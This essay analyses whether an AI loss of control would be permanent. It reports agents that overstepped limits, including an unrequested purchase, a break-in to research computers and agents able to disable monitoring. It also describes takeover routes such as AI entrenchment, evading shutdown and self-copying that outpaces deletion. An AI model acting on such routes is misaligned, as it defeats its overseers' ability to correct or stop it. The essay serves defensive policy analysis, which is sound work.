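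The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, because they would slow down too. Mowshowitz doubts that China would advance the frontier much on its own. But if Amodei is right about the lead and Chinese progress is largely independent, a two-year delay would require China's agreement. The events of 2026 showed that the premise that AI development can't be slowed is false for delays of weeks, but it could still be true for delays of years.

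## Whether a loss would be permanent, and whether it has already happened

People may fail to delay AI long enough, and systems able to escape human control may arrive before anyone can dependably control them. The permanence premise adds that people would never regain control once they lost it. This is harder to establish than the risk of a disaster, because it requires every later attempt at recovery to fail.

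Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to restore it. A government that hands decisions to AI still has a realistic way to restore its influence while it can overrule the system, replace it or change the law that put it in charge.

### Degrees of loss

For their playbook on loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four governance definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They rated those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Stopping the harm, which they compare to catching a row of dominoes mid-fall, doesn't undo the damage already done.

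| Degree | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily stop, costing less than about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, with no recovery | 4 |

An OpenAI agent's purchase of a product was a deviation, because its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports barely function. People eventually take the affected systems offline and recover slowly. The break-ins of 2026 count as deviations on this scale unless they turn out to have done far more damage than it seems.

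The playbook offers little evidence for the premise that a loss would be permanent. All four strict scenarios end in human extinction, which is permanent by definition. Stix and colleagues left out scenarios in which people survive without power because they considered these too uncertain. They also used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a loss that does little economic damage but lasts forever. To test the premise, we must examine the mechanisms that might prevent recovery.

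### AI systems that resist correction

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a worst case in which a power-seeking AI has entrenched itself, expects people to try to contain it, and prepares countermeasures. It may also control money or physical assets. Containment might then only delay the AI. To regain control, people would have to find the computers it runs on and cut off their electricity and network connections before it could move elsewhere. The paper recommends that governments prepare by giving regulators the power to order emergency shutdowns and by making it possible to split networks into separate parts.

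Recovery seems possible because AI systems depend on people. Their chips need electricity and repairs, and in July OpenAI could still stop its agents by shutting down its own machines. To hold out permanently against everyone, an AI would need its own power stations, chip factories and defences, or enough people willing to run them for it. It might get that help through payment, persuasion or threats, so the need for human labour makes a permanent takeover harder but doesn't rule it out.

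Some critics doubt that AI systems and people would fight. Economic models of war usually predict that rational opponents will prefer a settlement, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning control of all the world's resources, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of those resources in a war. The AI can expect 80% from fighting (90% minus 10%), and people can expect nothing (10% minus 10%). Both sides would therefore do better with any settlement that gives the AI between 80% and 100%.

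The numbers are invented, but they show that peace could still leave people with very little. A settlement also has to last. If the AI will be stronger next year, people need some assurance that it won't demand more then, and nobody knows how the AI could provide that.

### Copies that nobody can recall

An AI model is a set of files, and a developer can't take back copies that are on other people's computers. If investigators have a 99% chance of finding each of 100 hidden copies, their chance of finding them all is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

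Copies that can spread by themselves are harder to remove. If each copy becomes g copies in a week, and defenders then delete a share r of the total, the number shrinks only when

g × (1 − r) < 1.

If the copies double every week, defenders have to delete more than half of them every week to reduce their number. If defenders deleted only 40%, the number would still grow by a fifth each week.

But people can keep control without deleting every copy. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onward. Security companies and internet authorities blocked many of the web addresses it used to receive instructions. Some copies survived for years, but the remaining copies did far less damage than people had feared. An AI model stored on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and the most capable models need many expensive chips. Governments could therefore concentrate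 on the data centres that can run many copies.

This defence will weaken as equally capable models become cheaper to run. A capable AI could also change its own methods in response to a blockade, whereas Conficker's creators had to update the worm themselves. Defenders would need their own AI systems that they could trust.

### Dependence on AI for essential services

People might be able to switch off an AI system but be unable to live without it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the term "slow capture" for growing dependence on AI across critical sectors while people's own skills and oversight decay. Regaining control would then require hospitals, power grids and banks to work without AI until it was replaced. A hostile system that resists shutdown or copies itself is also more dangerous when people depend on AI, because they may hesitate to shut down the networks it runs on.

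*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for the loss of human expertise in institutions. Institutions can still rebuild that expertise until they cross the threshold, after which rebuilding would be so expensive compared with using AI that no institution would rationally choose to pay for it. According to the paper, the threshold probably depends on how fast AI improves and how deeply institutions have delegated to it, but the paper doesn't specify where it lies.

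This threshold is economic, so a society that cared enough about control could pay to cross back over it. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in 1998 and restored the subject in 2015, partly because attackers might disrupt satellite navigation. Restoring it was easy because the method was in books and other sailors still practised it. A hospital that had used AI to make diagnoses for 40 years might have nobody left to teach doctors how to diagnose without it. Keeping some people in practice and regularly rehearsing work without AI would make recovery much cheaper.

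### The slow transfer of decisions

People could also lose control without any AI system resisting them or escaping. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. Citizens can steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike. They also have influence simply because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

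If AI does the work instead, this second kind of influence disappears and the first kind weakens. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

People might grow richer while this happened. Suppose they control 90% of the economy at first and AI systems effectively control the other 10%. If the part people control grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 20%, after 20 years people are almost 50% richer, but their share has fallen to 26%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

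The state could protect citizens by taxing AI companies and giving citizens the money, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think attempts to protect one part of society often shift the burden to another in this way. Companies can also spend their AI profits on lobbying for fewer restrictions, which leads to larger profits.

This is why Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss effectively irreversible. To recover their influence, people would need the bargaining power they had lost. There might be no hostile system to switch off, because each AI could be doing what its owner asked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the process could start with people who work alongside AI assistants. If these teams outcompete people working alone but their output reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work could drift away from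 what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. Researchers could measure the loss, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Governments could limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They could also strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes. The fourth is research into how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human interests. Limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps, because countries that adopted them might fall behind those that didn't. *Policy myopia* adds that a formal right to challenge AI decisions could backfire if it made institutions look accountable and so helped them delegate even more to AI.

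One objection is that people don't need to work to keep their power. Retired people live on savings and pensions, and the law protects their property even though younger people could overpower them. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that the English landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Retired people also live among relatives, and among voters who expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would not have these reasons to protect human property.

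Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one treat people as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas real societies notice harmful changes and fight over them. For example, film and television writers in the United States went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. He also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so events could branch or reverse instead of converging on one global outcome.

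Jedlička's argument makes gradual disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't show that people could reverse a loss that had already happened. By then their resistance would have failed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run police and surveillance to make later revolts much harder. The Luddites, Jedlička's own example, smashed textile machines in 1811 and 1812 but had little lasting effect on the technology. Differences between countries are more promising, because even one powerful country that kept its people in charge could help others recover, provided it could keep up economically and militarily.

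The slow transfer of decisions to AI is the strongest argument that a loss of control would be permanent, because it would also remove the means of recovery. But it is also the mechanism that gives people the most time to respond, and Kulveit and colleagues say intervention is still possible. Most people still have jobs, and governments still depend on their taxes.

### Points of no return before any takeover

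Even a permanent loss might become unavoidable long before anyone noticed it. Kokotajlo gave three examples of how people could pass the point of no return before AI held any political power:

- A developer has built a superhuman AI and kept it confined, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems are spreading through the economy. Capabilities are improving much faster than safety methods, and so much money is at stake that opponents can block any slowdown.
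- AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take the risk seriously.

The second example is the closest to the situation in December 2026. AI is speeding up its own development, and no federal law in the United States limits the pace. But the example also requires that the opponents of a slowdown can't be beaten. The heads of several leading AI companies now say they want a slowdown, and voters and courts have only begun to deal with the question. The public concern of those company heads and of Xi Jinping is evidence against the third example. The first example depends on whether rivals would respond to a warning in time, which nobody has tested with a superhuman AI.

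The lack of an economic boom isn't reassuring by itself. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo points out that an AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can replace them throughout the economy, but a single system that gave a political faction decisive advice could be worth running at a million dollars a day. He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't accelerate much until about 1850. He thinks it was already very hard by 1700 for other peoples to change the outcome.

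The same history is mixed evidence about whether a loss of power is permanent, though losing power for two centuries is a catastrophe even if it is later regained. Most of the colonies in Asia and Africa became independent in the 20th century, but the indigenous peoples of the Americas never regained most of their land.

Kokotajlo also wrote that an AI might need only to neutralise its opponents, who were then a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. That would be much harder now that state attorneys general, a UN panel and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have raised the alarm.

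### The case that AI safety researchers have lost

*Have we already lost?*, a series posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, asks whether the AI safety community has passed its point of no return. Its author helped write an early proposal for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company promises to stop developing more capable models if tests reveal dangers it can't yet manage.

The series begins with a plan that many in the community had followed since 2024. The first step was to buy time, preferably through policies like these. The second was to build AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and to find ways to control it, even if those would fail on stronger systems. The third was to use the AI's work to solve the remaining technical and political problems. This step received the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

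The plan depended on people defining the technical problems well enough for AI to work on them. That now looks doubtful for problems without a checkable answer, because AI models are still poor judges of safety proposals. The plan's timing has also gone wrong. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, the models of late 2026 are close to the level intended for the second step, but the first step has gained only weeks.

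*Have we already lost?* gives five reasons for having become more pessimistic, and events since April have affected them differently.

Companies seemed unlikely to keep their voluntary commitments. Other companies' policies were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own. The pauses in training since then show that companies will sometimes stop without a law requiring it, but only briefly and on conditions they set themselves.

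AI progress was consistent with the full automation of coding by 2028. The measurements published in November have strengthened this reason more than any other.

Ambitious research, including attempts to explain in detail how AI models work inside, had mostly not succeeded. AI agents have since reduced known faults in small models, which is useful but isn't the general solution those researchers were seeking.

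The community had put most of its talent into Anthropic. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, too few skilled people may be left elsewhere to correct it. A commenter called this an exaggeration and pointed to the many other safety organisations. METR's investigations inside OpenAI and Anthropic support the commenter, since outsiders found and published problems, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence from one report.

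The US government opposed AI safety work and made international cooperation harder. It has since shown that it can take a leading company's models off the market, and has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. But Donald Trump still dismisses fear of AI. The series also criticises the Pentagon for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

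### Why the series answers no

*Have we already lost?* nevertheless concludes that the community hasn't lost. Several of its reasons concern people who might still act. Hardly anyone in AI companies or governments wants misaligned AI to kill them. American voters distrust AI and big technology companies, though mostly because of jobs and electricity use. Government safety institutes and company safety teams had survived, and many had grown. The series also predicted that concrete dangers would persuade people better than abstract arguments had. Within months, the Hugging Face break-in confirmed this by leading to paused training and calls for a slowdown.

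Other reasons have held up less well. The series argued that quarrels with the United States had made European governments more willing to act against dangerous AI development. One commenter asked what a European leader could do to slow down Anthropic, then suggested that the Netherlands could refuse to supply chipmaking machines. No European government has tried anything so drastic, so this influence remains theoretical.

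The series also described Anthropic's strong position as good news, because a safety-minded company with a lead of six months to a year could slow down without falling behind. Anthropic has remained among the leaders, but OpenAI announced a model with comparable hacking ability within five months of Mythos Preview, and a lead that short allows little delay.

Events have badly weakened one reason. According to the series in April, simple methods of alignment and control were still working, and nobody had seen AI systems deliberately sabotage a laboratory's processes. In July OpenAI's agents broke into its research computers, and by October the company had found agents in internal use that could disable monitoring. Newer models do much better in tests of such behaviour, so the methods haven't failed completely, but people can no longer cite an absence of serious incidents as evidence that they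 work.

A commenter on the first part of the series objected to its definition of losing, because the AI safety community may lose its influence while other people can still steer events. Another commenter said the 2024 plan belonged to only one part of that community. The series can therefore show that one group's plan has mostly failed, but not that humanity has lost. The same distinction limits the series' reassuring conclusion, because a researcher may still have useful work to do even when no government is willing to act on the results.

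### Being behind and having lost

Russell's inequality, A < C (less time until loss of control than until a solution), is a forecast for the present course, which people may still be able to change. It can't by itself mark a point of no return. A test for that has to use the best that people could do. Let D* be the longest delay they could still bring about, and C* the shortest time in which they could solve the problem with the greatest feasible effort. People have passed the point of no return when

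A + D* < C*.

Suppose loss of control is three years away (A = 3) and a solution is five years away at the present pace (C = 5). Russell's inequality holds, and people are two years behind. They could still succeed if they could delay loss of control by a year (D* = 1) and, with a much larger effort, solve the problem in three and a half years (C* = 3.5), because they would then have four years to do it.

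If they do nothing, A keeps shrinking while C* stays at three and a half years. In this example, they pass the point of no return after six months. If an agreement with China raised the possible delay to two years, they would have 18 months to start.

Nobody knows the real values of D* and C* or can infer them from current trends, because D* depends on governments that haven't yet tried to slow AI down, and C* depends on research that nobody has funded on that scale.

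### A published chain of premises

The philosopher Leonard Dung has made one of the most explicit arguments for permanent loss. He concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he thinks extinction is the most likely form. His premises are:

1. By 2100 humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, somebody will.
3. If somebody builds it, at least some of it will be misaligned.
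4. If some of it is misaligned, at least some of that AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung supports the second premise by pointing to the profits and military advantages that AI offers, and he expects falling costs to allow many developers to build it. He accepts the third because every one of those developers would have to align its AI successfully. He bases the fourth on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, but concedes that an AI with a messy set of motives might not seek power.

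The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed when it tried. The question of permanence therefore belongs to the first premise. Someone who thinks people would eventually recover from an AI takeover should reject that premise, however impressive they expect AI to become. Dung's argument also doesn't require AI to outpace human adaptation. It could work even if AI improved slowly, as long as developers failed to align it by 2100.

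If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is again about 33%. Multiplying is correct if the premises are independent, or if each 80% already assumes that the earlier premises are true. It can be wrong if someone judges each premise separately, because the premises may depend on each other. For example, weak governments and reckless companies would make it more likely both that somebody builds dangerous AI and that some of it is misaligned.

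Suppose there is an even chance that the world is a reckless one, where each premise has a 96% chance of being true, or a careful one, where each has a 64% chance. The average for each premise is still 80%. The chance that all five are true is now

½ × 0.96⁵ + ½ × 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.46.

One premise can also make another less likely. The first would do this to the second if more dangerous AI frightened governments into stopping its development. If five premises are each judged 80% likely, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how they are related.

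Other routes could lead to the same outcome. Dung notes that people might deliberately use AI to seize power or destroy humanity, so he regards his argument as giving a minimum probability. Gradual disempowerment is another route that doesn't require AI to rebel. If these routes together have a 20% chance of producing the outcome when the main one doesn't, the total probability rises from 33% to 46% (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2). Including the dependence from the example above raises it to 57%.

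These totals depend on the 80% figures. If someone gives each premise a 50% chance and treats the premises as independent, the result is 3%, and the other routes matter far more than the main one. The calculation is most useful for showing which premise a person doubts and how much that doubt changes the conclusion.

### Why a 90% belief doesn't make action pointless

Someone who is 90% sure that humanity has already lost still gives it a 10% chance of being able to win. Let p be the probability that all is lost, and r the amount by which a measure would reduce the risk of disaster if it isn't. The expected reduction in risk is

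(1 − p) × r.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points if people can still prevent it. If the probability p that it is already too late is 0.9, the measure cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, that would save 40 million lives on average. The measure is a tenth as valuable at p = 0.9 as at p = 0, and it is worthless only at p = 1.

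Pessimism can still change which measures are justified. If this measure delayed new medicines and so caused ten million deaths, it would still be justified at p = 0.9. At p = 0.99 it would not be, because it would save only four million lives on average. A small chance of success doesn't justify a measure that does great harm whether or not people have already lost.

Believing that all is lost can also help make it true. Jedlička mentions the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If researchers stop working on control and officials stop seeking agreements, solutions take longer to find and any delay that agreements could achieve gets shorter.

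Forecasters who expect very fast progress are still making plans. *Introducing Plan A*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, describes, year by year, how things could go well from now until 2040. Kokotajlo described it as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's own plan would lead to an outcome as good.

Some preparations would help even if a loss of control is certain to come. A hospital that can run without AI, or a government that has rehearsed an emergency shutdown, has a better chance of recovering from such a loss. These preparations might keep the loss from being permanent.
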